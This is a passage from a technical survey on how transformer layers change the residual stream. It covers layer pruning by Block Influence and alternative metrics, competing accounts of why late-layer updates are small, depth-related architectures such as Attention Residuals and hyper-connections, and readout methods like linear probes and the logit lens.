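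In a small example, each state has three coordinates. The network ignores the third and answers A if the first is larger than the second, or B if it is smaller. Every input starts as (0, 1, 0), and the correct answer is A.

| Layer | What it adds | State afterwards | Turning angle | Answer without this layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 10) | 84° | A |
| 2 | 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 10) | 5.7° | B |
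| 3 | 10 times the first coordinate to the first; −10 to the third | (11, 1, 0) | 84° | Tie |

Layer 2 has a Block Influence of 0.005, so a pruning method would delete it first. Layer 3 would then receive (0, 1, 10). Ten times zero is zero, so the output would be (0, 1, 0) and the answer would change to B. RMSNorm would not prevent this, because a coordinate of zero stays zero after rescaling.

Layer 1 turns the state by 84 degrees, but removing layer 1 gives an output of (11, 1, −10), and the answer is still A. The large ignored coordinate also hides layer 2's effect, much as a massive activation would. Without that coordinate, layer 2 would turn the state by 45 degrees.

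Hinostroza and colleagues prove that, for any labelled dataset in which all inputs differ, there is a network of this type that classifies every example correctly but gets every example wrong when one of its middle layers is deleted. That layer has the lowest "cosine similarity score" in the network, as close to zero as desired. The score is one minus the cosine, the same quantity as Block Influence, so a low score means that the layer's input and output are very similar.

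For C classes, the general construction uses 2C + 1 coordinates: one per class for the answer, one that the output ignores, and C in which the embedding records the input's class. The first layer adds a large number M to the ignored coordinate. The second adds a small number δ to the correct class. The third raises that δ to M, removes M from the ignored coordinate and adds δ to a wrong class. In the full network, the M on the correct class exceeds the δ on the wrong one, but without the second layer only the δ on the wrong class remains. With an odd number of classes, the δ meant for a wrong class lands on the correct label for one class, but changing the labels fixes this. A larger M brings the second layer's score closer to zero.

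This network has memorised its data, since the embedding already contains every answer. The theorem proves that a small turn does not guarantee a small loss, but only measurements can show how often a small turn comes with a large loss in trained models.

### How well the turn predicts the damage

Hinostroza and colleagues deleted single layers from three 32-layer models, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, and measured the change in accuracy on ten tasks. They left out the first two and last two layers, whose importance is easy to recognise. That left 28 middle layers in each model, for a total of 840 combinations of model, task and layer.

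| Model | Correlation between score and change in accuracy | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | −0.46 | 21% |
| Mistral | −0.23 | 5% |
| OLMo | −0.15 | 2% |

The correlations are negative, which is consistent with the assumption behind pruning, because removing layers with larger turns tended to reduce accuracy more. But the relationship was moderate at best. In OLMo, the turn explained almost none of the variation, as shown by the squared correlation in the last column.

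They then ranked the 28 layers by score and by the actual damage from removing each one. The two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases, and differed substantially in 53.6%. A random order would get 96.4% of the ranks wrong, since each layer has a 1 in 28 chance of landing in the right place, so the score was barely better than chance at predicting exact ranks. But removing different layers may do similar amounts of damage, in which case small fluctuations decide their order. The 53.6% is more informative because it leaves out the near misses.

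The clearest failure was layer 16 of OLMo. It had a low score, but deleting it reduced accuracy by 66% on average across the ten datasets. Without it, OLMo did no better than guessing on the harder ARC set of science questions.

Two features of the study probably make the correlations look weaker. It leaves out the outermost layers, which the score correctly rates as important, so some of the score's correct predictions aren't counted. For four of the datasets, it also measures accuracy only on the last token of each example but averages the score over all tokens.

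### Removable for which task?

How far a layer turns its input is a poor guide to which tasks depend on that layer. Men and colleagues got the same list of layers to delete from Llama 2 whether they computed Block Influence on books or on MMLU questions, and took this as a sign of robustness. Hinostroza and colleagues also found nearly the same scores across datasets, but the effect of deleting a layer varied widely. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of maths instructions and by about 1% on a set of coding instructions. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral improved accuracy on the maths set by about 25%.

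As an alternative score, they propose the share of a model's lead over guessing that disappears with the layer:

$$\text{relevance} = 1 - \frac{\max(\text{accuracy without the layer} - \text{guessing},\; 0)}{\text{accuracy of the full model} - \text{guessing}}$$

If a model scores 80% on four-choice questions and 60% without some layer, the layer's relevance is 1 − 35/55, or 0.36. A negative value means the model does better without the layer.

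Choosing layers this way, Hinostroza and colleagues deleted 22% of the layers in Llama 3 8B and kept HellaSwag accuracy above 75%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell only a little when they deleted two layers. The immediate decline that Gromov and colleagues saw on reasoning tasks may therefore come partly from deleting the wrong layers. The comparison is not entirely even, because the accuracy method chose layers using each task's own training questions, and it deleted them one at a time, measuring again after each deletion. When Hinostroza and colleagues used the same step-by-step procedure with the cosine method, accuracy on HellaSwag declined less abruptly.

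Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, found that the best layers to delete also depend on how damage is measured. They removed seven or nine layers from three models of about 8 billion parameters each. When they tried to keep perplexity low on web text, the search mostly chose neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the model. When they tried to preserve the model's preference for correct answers to common-sense questions, the chosen layers were more spread out.

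Choosing which layers to remove so as to preserve a model's multiple-choice answers can leave it useless for writing text. Removing seven layers chosen this way from one version of Qwen3 8B raised its average perplexity from 15.6 to 7,165. The model still averaged 55.4% on six multiple-choice tests, compared with 74.1% for the full model and 37.5% for guessing.

### Deleting several layers

As with linear replacements, deleting several layers together can do more damage than the separate deletions suggest. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) reports that deleting three layers of GPT-2 Medium one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 5.4% and 6.5%. Deleting all three together raised it by 22.3%, more than the 17% sum of the separate increases.

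The ranking can also change as layers are removed. Hinostroza and colleagues found that layer 17 of Mistral was moderately relevant for maths at first and became highly relevant once later layers were gone. Removing eight layers chosen from the initial accuracy-based ranking left the model with an accuracy of 0.22, while measuring again after every deletion led to a different eight and an accuracy of 0.44.

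Cosine scores changed much less. Deleting a layer cannot affect the scores of earlier layers. In these tests it only raised the scores of later ones, probably because it usually leaves a shorter state, which later updates turn further.

This shortening can itself do harm, and cosine similarity does not detect it. Deleting seven layers that each lengthen the state by 5% would leave the state 29% shorter than it was during training, so the next layer's update would be 41% larger relative to it. In *Prune & Comp*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that every layer of LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B increased the average size of the state's coordinates, in one early layer by more than 70%.

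They compensate by multiplying the state by a constant α, the average growth that the deleted layer would have produced. This needs no extra step when the model runs. They multiply the embedding and the output matrices of all earlier sublayers by α, and since normalisation ignores length, those sublayers otherwise work as before. With five layers of LLaMA-3-8B deleted, average perplexity fell from 28.7 under ordinary Block Influence pruning to 14.6. The full model scored 8.5. Part of the gain came from choosing the layers step by step, which the ordinary method did not do. (Chen and colleagues define Block Influence as the cosine itself, so in their paper a high value marks a layer for deletion.)

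### What similarity has in its favour

Despite its errors, cosine similarity is useful when speed matters. It can score every layer after running each text through the model once, while the accuracy method requires running the texts again for each layer tested. Deleting a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B took Hinostroza and colleagues 8.6 minutes with cosine similarity and 4.6 hours with accuracy, averaged over four datasets.

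Cosine similarity also did fairly well when they wanted one pruned model for many tasks. They deleted a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks:

| Measure used to choose layers | Data used to choose them | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | | 70.0 |
| Accuracy | All eight benchmarks | 65.0 |
| Accuracy | Easy ARC questions | 63.2 |
| Cosine of a layer's input and output | All eight benchmarks | 60.1 |
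| Cosine of the model's final outputs | All eight benchmarks | 56.2 |
| Accuracy | Web text | 50.2 |
| Perplexity | All eight benchmarks | 47.1 |

Measuring accuracy gave the best result, but only with suitable data. With web text, it did much worse than cosine similarity, which scored about 60 regardless of the data. Being insensitive to the task makes cosine similarity a weaker measure of what a layer does, but it helps when someone doesn't know how people will use the pruned model.

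Healing reduces the differences further. After fine-tuning, models missing a quarter of their layers performed almost equally well however Hinostroza and colleagues had chosen the layers to remove, and even random choices were competitive. With half the layers removed, the choice mattered again. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the accuracy method scored 42.2, cosine similarity 31.2 and random choice 20.5. The turning angle therefore contains information about which layers can be removed.

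### Weighting the turn by its effect on the output

A better measure would give more weight to changes that later layers amplify and less to changes that never reach the output. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, makes this possible. For each layer, it provides a matrix J that estimates how a small change in the state at that layer alters the final state. J is an average of derivatives over many texts and includes effects on later tokens.

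Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026), in *Output-Aware Block Influence*, multiply a layer's input and output by J before taking the cosine:

$$\text{J-BI} = 1 - \text{mean}\,\cos(J h_{\text{in}},\, J h_{\text{out}})$$

They also test a version that continues to the scores for the next token. In the three-layer network above, ignoring normalisation, J multiplies the first coordinate by 11 for layers 1 and 2. It changes nothing for layer 3, which has no layers after it. The turns then become:

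| Layer | Ordinary turn | Turn in the final state | Turn in the answer scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84° | 84° | 0° |
| 2 | 5.7° | 48° | 85° |
| 3 | 84° | 84° | 40° |

Multiplying by J makes layer 2's small turn much larger because layer 3 will amplify it. Layer 1's turn is still present in the final state and disappears only in the answer scores, which ignore the coordinate it changed.

Lemoi and colleagues removed eight layers from each of three models and averaged accuracy over up to 18 tasks:

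| Model | Full model | Block Influence | J-BI, final state | J-BI, token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.1 | 38.2 | 44.7 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 31.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.0 | 31.3 | 50.6 | 50.7 |

Measuring the turn in the final state raised accuracy by about 7 points in Qwen and Llama and by 19 in Gemma. Using the token scores instead was less reliable, although it worked perfectly in the small example.

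Gemma gained most because ordinary Block Influence selected layers for removal from a sensitive region in the middle, roughly layers 20 to 28. These layers turn the state only slightly, but deleting one of them multiplied perplexity by up to 20. This is also the region where Gemma's coming predictions first became readable through the lens. In Qwen and Llama, the two measures agreed on three quarters of the layers to remove, so there was less to correct.

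The angle was still necessary. When Lemoi and colleagues ranked layers only by the length of their updates after multiplication by J, accuracy was worse than with Block Influence in all three models. That ranking favoured deleting early layers, which is very damaging, possibly because J describes small changes, while early updates are often large relative to the state.

Even with the better choice of layers, the damage was serious. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K with written reasoning fell from 94% to 3%, although its MMLU accuracy fell only from 71% to 67%. The method also needs a lens for the model. Lemoi and colleagues used existing lenses and did not count the resources needed to make them.

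### Deleting, swapping and replacing

Researchers also call a layer redundant when another layer can replace it. Garcia distinguishes two tests of this idea. In a replacement test, he copies one layer's weights over another's, so the model runs one layer twice and loses the other. In an interchange test, he swaps the order of two layers. In both tests, he measures how much the next-token probabilities change.

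Interchange is the gentler test because no layer disappears. If swapping two layers changes little, neither depends much on what the other adds. That does not prove that the model can do without one of them, so Garcia used both tests to choose layers and then deleted those layers. The table gives the rise in perplexity, with ordinary Block Influence for comparison:

| Model | Layers deleted | Interchange | Replacement | Block Influence |
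|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 10.2% | 48.1% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 45.4% | 116.5% | 259.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 40.3% | 39.1% | 489.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 85.0% | 84.7% | 764.7% |

In Qwen, the interchange test led to much safer deletions than the replacement test, while in Llama the two were equally good. For Qwen, Garcia took the interchange test's choices from a single stretch of similar layers. Deleting three layers that were more spread out raised perplexity by 15.3%, still far less than deleting the replacement test's choices.

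A test that predicts damage well across all layers can still be a poor guide to which set of layers to delete. When Garcia deleted Qwen's layers one at a time, replacement scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the damage, compared with 0.57 for interchange and 0.35 for Block Influence. But the result of pruning depends only on the layers at the bottom of the ranking and the combined effect of deleting them. The correlations also come from a small sample of text.

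The very poor results for Block Influence in Llama may not be reliable. Garcia's version selected layers 2, 3 and 5, whereas Lemoi and colleagues, who left out the first 16 tokens of each text, found that Block Influence selected mostly late layers in the same model. If Garcia treated all tokens as one long vector, the first token's huge and nearly constant state would dominate the cosine, especially in early layers, where the other tokens' states are still short.

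Layers that pass a replacement test can still have incompatible weights. Layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium were the most interchangeable pair by Garcia's replacement measure, and deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by only 5.1%. Merging the two into one layer with averaged weights raised perplexity by 677%.

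## Whether small late updates are refinement or wasted capacity

Pruning shows which parts a trained model can do without, but not whether the late layers would have done more with a different design or different training. If their updates are small because little work remains by then, changing the design should barely lower the loss. If the residual stream's large norm limits their effect, a new design should lower the loss, most of all in deep models.

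### Refining an existing prediction

Deep learning researchers used to assume that each layer computes more abstract features than the one before. *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* proposed instead that groups of successive layers refine a single estimate. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave this idea a mathematical form. Let ℒ(h) be the loss when the network's final classifier reads the state h directly. If a layer adds a small update f, then to first order

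$$\mathcal{L}(h+f) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + f\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h)$$

The gradient ∇ℒ(h) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so an update lowers the loss if its dot product with the gradient is negative. Repeating the step for every layer from i to the end gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} f_j\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_j)$$

Training lowers the left side, which pushes the dot products on the right toward negative values. Each layer then resembles a step of gradient descent on the state.

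To check this, Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's output and the loss gradient in image networks, and the results supported the argument. The first few layers mostly learned new representations, while the higher ones refined them. Belrose and colleagues ran a similar test on language models in their 2023 paper on the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, and also found that updates pointed against the gradient.

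A negative dot product between a layer's update and the loss gradient doesn't distinguish refinement from the alternatives, because any small update that lowers the loss has one. A layer that averages out the errors of other layers would have one too, as would a layer whose update points in the right direction but is too small to lower the loss much.

If late layers all made the same kind of update, several of them might work with one set of weights. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that sharing weights between layers without other changes made the states grow out of control and the network overfit, although existing remedies reduced both problems.

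### Averaging out errors

Take a network with three linear layers and skip connections. Its output is (I + W₃)(I + W₂)(I + W₁)x, which multiplies out to

$$x + W_1x + W_2x + W_3x + W_2W_1x + W_3W_1x + W_3W_2x + W_3W_2W_1x$$

Each of the eight terms is a path through a different subset of the layers, and a network with L layers has 2^L such paths. Deleting the second layer removes four of the eight paths and leaves the other four unchanged. Without skip connections, the only path is W₃W₂W₁x, and deleting any layer breaks it. In 2016, Veit and colleagues proposed that residual networks behave like ensembles of shallower networks, whose errors partly cancel. The expansion is exact only for linear layers, and because the paths share weights, their errors may not be independent.

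Averaging predicts how the loss should fall with depth. Suppose the layers together need to add a vector u, and each of L layers contributes u/L plus an error e/L. If the errors are independent, average zero and have a mean squared length of s², the total error has a mean squared length of

$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} e_l\right\rVert^2 = \frac{s^2}{L}$$

Near its minimum, the loss rises with the squared error, so doubling the number of layers, L, should halve the part of the loss that comes from limited depth. Each update also shrinks in proportion to 1/L, and the middle layers' turning angles in the Pythia models roughly follow the same pattern.

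Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues tested the prediction on about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in 2022 to study how loss depends on model size and data. They fitted a sum of separate terms for width m, depth L and training data D, plus a floor E that no model can get below:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + E$$

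The depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, so the depth term falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

An inverse law can also arise when layers follow a smooth path in small steps. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When the large network's layers had unrelated weights, the exponent was about 1. When its layers all had the same weights, so that the state followed a smooth path, the exponent was about 1 early in training and rose to 3. However, it stayed near 1 if the target probabilities were sharply peaked, because training then took longer. The researchers favour averaging as the explanation for real language models, partly because neighbouring updates in the Pythia models are only weakly related, which doesn't fit a smooth path.

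Muhtar and colleagues trained models with equal width and different depths, which allows a rough check of how perplexity falls with depth. Perplexity was 13.72 with 12 layers, 13.65 with 16, 13.53 with 24 and 13.47 with 32. An inverse law in depth, fitted to the first and last values, predicts 13.62 and 13.52 for the two in between, but a logarithmic law fits at least as well, and four models are too few to tell which is right. Going from 12 to 32 layers lowered perplexity by only 0.25, while the number of parameters grew about 2.6 times. It also added only six effective layers, where a layer counts as effective if replacing it with a linear map raises the loss by more than 10%.

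Pure averaging can't be the whole explanation in every model. Members of an ensemble don't need access to each other's results, but in Llama 3.1 8B, enlarging one layer's update made the next layer's update oppose it more strongly.

### Suppression by a long stream

Late layers might also have useful work to do but too little influence on a residual stream with a large norm to do it. "The Curse of Depth" raises this concern, though the variance argument for it has gaps.

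| Account | Why late updates are small | Expected result of freeing late layers to turn the state further |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | The prediction is already nearly right | Little gain, or overshooting |
| Averaging | Each layer supplies a fraction of a shared change | Little gain unless layers start doing different things |
| Suppression | A long state dilutes each update | Lower loss, with a larger gain in deeper models |

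Both accounts can be true, since a layer can refine a prediction and still have less influence than would be useful. Architectural changes are informative because they directly alter the dilution of late updates.

### LayerNorm Scaling

LayerNorm Scaling, the remedy that Sun and colleagues proposed for the Curse of Depth, divides the normalised input of both sublayers in layer l by the square root of l:

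$$h_l = h_{l-1} + F_l\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\,\text{Norm}(h_{l-1})\right)$$

The first layer receives its input at full scale, while the 32nd receives its input scaled to 18%. Smaller inputs produce smaller updates, which slow the growth of the residual stream.

It is less clear whether the late layers then turn the state further. In an untrained network with perpendicular updates of length 1, the state before layer 32 has length √32, or 5.66, and the update turns it by 10 degrees. Suppose instead that each update shrinks in proportion to its layer's scaled input, so that the update at layer ℓ has length 1/√ℓ. The squared length of the state before layer 32 is then 1 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/31, or about 5.0, so the state has length 2.24. The update has length 0.18 and turns the state by 4.5 degrees. At the start of training, the scaling therefore makes late turns smaller, because it shrinks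 the update by a larger factor than the state.

The design also can't represent more functions than an ordinary pre-norm model, which can compute exactly the same function if the learned factors of Norm are divided by √l in each layer. Any benefit must therefore come from how the model trains. In a 24-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters, *LayerRoPE* found that training largely reversed the scaling. At the attention input, the learned factors combined with the scaling never fell below about 75% of their first-layer size, while the scaling alone would have reduced them to about 20%.

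In *LayerRoPE*'s experiments, LayerNorm Scaling left the final variance at less than a third of the ordinary pre-norm model's, but its effect on loss varied. In models with 6.7 billion parameters, it lowered the loss from 2.545 to 2.464, although all designs shared one untuned learning rate. In very narrow models, it did worse beyond 96 layers, even at its best learning rate for each depth.

A model can reach a lower loss while relying less on its late layers. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, with and without LayerNorm Scaling. The scaling slightly improved the smaller model's loss, from 2.18 to 2.16, and worsened the larger model's from 1.96 to 1.97. At both sizes, the model with scaling relied less on its late layers than the ordinary model did. It had a lower depth score,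 a measure that Csordás and colleagues introduced, and its intermediate predictions matched the final ones at earlier layers.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found in *DepthBench* that the design's angles between layers broadly resembled those of ordinary pre-norm models. But they measured the angles at a fifth of the design's best learning rate, and the learning rate changes the angles.

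### Setting the turn directly

The norm-agnostic network of Figliolia and Millidge separates the state's direction from its length. Let u be the state rescaled to length √d, where d is its number of coordinates. Each sublayer computes an output from u, subtracts the output's mean and removes the part parallel to u. It then rescales the remainder to length √d, which gives a vector v perpendicular to u. The new direction is

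$$u_{\text{new}} = \frac{u + \alpha m\,v}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2m^2}}$$

Here α is a number learned for each sublayer, and m is a number between 0 and 1 that the sublayer computes from u. The turning angle is the arctangent of αm, regardless of the state's length. The network stores the accumulated growth in length separately and uses it at the end to make the predicted probabilities more or less concentrated.

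Figliolia and Millidge first tried multiplying each layer's ordinary output by the length of the state. Training was unstable because early outputs pointed largely in the same direction as the state, so each layer multiplied the state's length and the growth compounded. Removing the part of the output parallel to the state prevented this.

They compared the finished design with ordinary transformers of 18 to 40 layers, keeping the number of parameters fixed by making deeper models narrower. The total angle through which the layers turned the state grew roughly in proportion to depth in the new design and more slowly in the ordinary models. The new design had a lower training loss at every depth, and the gap was largest in the deepest models. Its accuracy on HellaSwag was 51.7% with 18 layers and 53.4% with 40, compared with 50.8% and 51.5% for the ordinary models.

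The values of αm also fit suppression better than the idea that late layers have little left to do. Training began with α equal to 1/√l, which reproduces the shrinking turns of an untrained pre-norm network. A large turn no longer required a long update, and by the end of training the average turn of the state was about the same at every depth.

The comparison doesn't show that the turns alone lowered the loss, because the design also centres the outputs, removes their parallel part and adds the gate m. In an earlier experiment by He, Zhang and Yan, removing the parallel part of attention updates was enough to improve a language model slightly.

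Even when the turns were spread more evenly across layers, some tokens did not need every layer. The network can calculate αm before running a sublayer and skip the sublayer if the turn would be a small fraction of its maximum. Models that skipped about 20 to 25% of the sublayer computation, and used the freed computation to train on more text, matched ordinary full-depth models at the same total computation.

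### A longer stream with better results

*LayerRoPE* describes a design that makes the residual stream vector longer and still lowers the loss, which suggests that length is not harmful in itself. The design replaces each layer's separate normalisation factors with shared ones, scaled and rotated according to depth, and applies such factors to each sublayer's output as well as its input. In the trained 1.3-billion-parameter models, late layers received smaller inputs than early ones, while the multiplier on their outputs was 6 to 25 times as large as in the first layer.

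The new design's final variance was four times that of the ordinary pre-norm model, but its loss was lower, at 2.505 compared with 2.648. With 6.7 billion parameters, its loss was 2.377, compared with 2.464 for LayerNorm Scaling. In the paper's experiments with only 128 coordinates per state, ordinary pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, while the new design kept improving almost steadily up to 512 layers.

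Late layers can therefore still be useful when the residual stream has a large norm, if they can write large enough updates. The multipliers on the outputs make this easier, as does Figliolia and Millidge's α. But weight decay can't be what limited the ordinary models here, because the language models in these comparisons were trained without it. The experiments tracked the stream's variance but not its turning angles, so they don't show how far the late layers turned the state.

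### Choosing what a layer reads

In a pre-norm model, every earlier update enters a later layer's input with a weight of 1, so a layer can reduce the influence of old content only by outweighing or cancelling it. Attention Residuals and hyper-connections let the weights vary.

Attention Residuals, a 2026 design from the team behind the Kimi language models, gives each sublayer a weighted average of the embedding v₀ and all previous sublayer outputs v₁, v₂ and so on:

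$$x_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} w_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad w_{l,i} \propto \exp\bigl(q_l\cdot\text{RMSNorm}(v_i)\bigr)$$

q_l is a learned query, and the weights add up to 1. The queries start at zero, so all the weights are equal and the average is the ordinary sum divided by the number of terms. Normalisation cancels that division, so the model begins training as a pre-norm transformer. As the queries change, a late layer can give most of its weight to a few earlier outputs.

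Hyper-connections keep several copies of the residual stream, usually four. Each sublayer reads a weighted sum of the streams and computes one update. The hyper-connection then mixes the streams with a small matrix and adds the update to each stream with a separate weight. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary residual connection. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections require the mixing matrix to have non-negative entries and each of its rows and columns to sum to 1, which prevents repeated mixing from amplifying the streams.

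Wang and colleagues compared ten designs, including these and ordinary pre-norm. Each model had about 400 million parameters, and they tuned the learning rate for each design. They varied the shape from 16 wide layers to 32 narrower ones, and tested some designs with up to 70 layers. In the 32-layer models, they also examined pairs of layers in the last three quarters of the network. The fourth column below gives the share of pairs in which skipping one layer changed the other's update by more than 45%. The last column gives the share in which swapping the two changed the loss by more than 15%.

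| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Strong dependence | Order matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Attention Residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |

Trading width for depth made the pre-norm model worse but improved the models with Attention Residuals and hyper-connections, which kept improving up to 70 layers. The advantage of Attention Residuals over pre-norm grew from 0.008 at 16 layers to 0.064 at 32, as expected under suppression. The pattern held for Attention Residuals at 1.6 billion parameters, but hyper-connections did not clearly benefit from depth at that size, perhaps because they needed more careful tuning.

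These pre-norm results don't conflict with the narrow models' improvement up to 256 layers. Those models kept their width and gained parameters with every layer, whereas Wang and colleagues had to narrow the stream for each layer they added.

States also turned further in the two new designs, and the turns varied more from layer to layer, but these angles don't measure the same thing as in a pre-norm model. For Attention Residuals, Wang and colleagues measured the angle between the weighted averages of earlier outputs that successive layers read. If two earlier outputs are perpendicular and equally long, and one layer weights them 0.9 and 0.1 while the next reverses the weights, the two averages are 77 degrees apart even if neither layer adds anything. For hyper-connections, they joined all four streams into one vector, so mixing the streams can turn it too. Some of the larger turns may therefore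 come from changes in what layers read, without layers writing more.

Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) show in *Delta Attention Residuals* that performance depends on what the model weights. Their reimplementation of Attention Residuals averaged whole states instead of separate outputs. Neighbouring states were so similar that the model could hardly weight one over another, and in the deep layers of a 28-layer model the largest weight fell to about 0.2. A model with one billion parameters and 36 layers reached a perplexity of 33.4, compared with 29.7 for an ordinary transformer. Weighting the updates instead, and adding the result to the ordinary stream, lowered perplexity to 29.1. These models were trained on only about 330 million tokens, so the differences might change with longer training.

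### When larger turns did not help

DepthBench also includes a variant of Attention Residuals and one of hyper-connections in which larger turns did not lead to steady gains from depth. The first, Block Attention Residuals, stores sums over groups of layers instead of every layer's output. Its states turned sharply at the boundaries between groups, but its loss was lowest with 20 layers, at 2.715, and had risen by 32. About the first quarter of the layers in the 32-layer model gave almost no weight to their own running sum, so they kept taking the embedding as input.

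Manifold-constrained hyper-connections also had more uneven turns than pre-norm, but performed best at 24 layers. Wang and colleagues trace this to repeated averaging, which makes early layers' contributions to the different streams nearly indistinguishable. Swapping layers also had less effect than in the unconstrained version.

In large models, the extra streams can remain distinct. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 43-layer model with 284 billion parameters and four constrained streams. After the first layer, the average cosine between the streams was about 0.4, or 66 degrees. A typical sublayer used about two of them. Layers in the first half mostly read two of the streams, and later layers mostly read the other two. Switching off the mixing in the second half raised perplexity by 1.9%, compared with 41% in the first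 half. The late layers therefore gain little from mixing, though they still depend on the separate streams that the earlier layers produced.

### Growing a model during training

Late layers can also become more useful without any change to the final architecture. A method called MIDAS starts with a shallow model, trains it for a while, copies a block of layers from the middle and inserts the copy next to the original. Both blocks then continue training and can diverge. The process repeats until the model reaches full depth. Kapl and colleagues tested this method with blocks of four layers, along with their own variant, LIDAS, which chooses the copied layers more exactly from the middle. Their results for models with 1.7 billion parameters were:

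| Training method | Validation loss | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

The grown models used their late layers more. Skipping these layers did more damage, and depth scores were higher. On a task that requires tracking variable values, the ordinary model nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models improved up to the last layer.

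The grown models also have a pre-norm stream, so this design doesn't force late layers to be idle. Some of the low use in ordinary models must come from how they are trained. The results also show that greater use of depth need not improve prediction in general. The grown models did better on maths problems, but their loss on ordinary text was no lower.

The grown models used their late layers more than the ordinary model did, yet swapping blocks of neighbouring layers damaged them less. This result does not fit Wang and colleagues' view that sensitivity to order is a sign that late layers do distinct work.

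### Do larger turns make a model better?

Designs with larger late turns often have lower loss, but experiments that change the turns more directly don't show that the turns cause it. Razzhigaev and colleagues penalised low cosine similarity between neighbouring layers, which discourages large turns, and their small models did better on language tasks. Figliolia and Millidge tried starting values of α that shrank more slowly with depth, allowing larger late turns from the beginning. Starting at 1/√l worked best, even though the turns later evened out. In De and Smith's image networks, updates that stayed as large as the state made very deep networks impossible to train.

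In Attention Residuals, hyper-connections and the norm-agnostic network, content from earlier layers limits a late layer's influence less strictly. This supports a modest version of the suppression account, in which ordinary pre-norm training leaves some capacity unused and freeing it can also produce larger turns, but it gives no reason to enlarge the turns for their own sake.

Models can still refine their predictions gradually when depth becomes more useful. In the hyper-connection models of Wang and colleagues, intermediate predictions approached the final one smoothly, as they did in the pre-norm models. Removing a single later layer still usually caused only a small drop in accuracy on science questions. Yet making the models deeper and narrower lowered the loss. Removing one layer from a trained model can therefore have little effect even when the model's depth improves its predictions.

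Whether that improvement is worthwhile also depends on the computation and memory it requires. At about the same number of parameters, going from 16 layers to 70 raised the computation needed to read a 4,096-token text by nearly half and more than doubled the memory for storing keys and values. A more direct test of the turn itself would compare the losses of otherwise identical norm-agnostic models, each with α fixed at a different value.

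## Reading a network one layer at a time

To learn what a model represents, researchers often search its state at one depth for something they can interpret, such as a likely next word or a direction that stands for a topic. The state's direction usually changes little from one layer to the next, so a method that works at one depth often works at neighbouring depths too. This similarity also makes it hard to tell which layer produced what the method found.

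### How far a readout carries over

The simplest readout is a linear probe. Researchers train a vector w so that its dot product with the state indicates some property, such as whether the text is in French. If w and the states all have length 1, the probe's score is the cosine between w and the state. When a layer turns the state by an angle θ, the old and new states are 2 sin(θ/2) apart, so the score changes by at most that much. If the cosine between the layer's input and output is 0.99, the score can change by at most about 0.14.

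That limit is large compared with typical scores. In 4,096 dimensions, a state unrelated to w typically scores within about 0.016 of zero, so a layer that turns the state directly towards w can raise the score by nine times that amount. A turn in an unrelated direction changes the score by only about 0.002. A probe therefore transfers well across layers that write nothing along w, but it can fail between two almost parallel states if the layer between them writes the property it detects.

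### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's final scoring matrix W to an intermediate state h_l and leaves out all the updates still to come:

$$\text{scores} = W\,\text{Norm}\Bigl(h_l + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1} f_j\Bigr), \qquad \text{lens} = W\,\text{Norm}(h_l)$$

In the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the lens to the 48-layer GPT-2 model. Readings from the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense, but by the middle layers the model's final prediction was usually among the most likely candidates. The lens shows how a prediction develops whether or not it is correct. After the words "model with 175", where the correct next word was "billion", the lens gave "million" at intermediate layers, and the model's final prediction was a comma.

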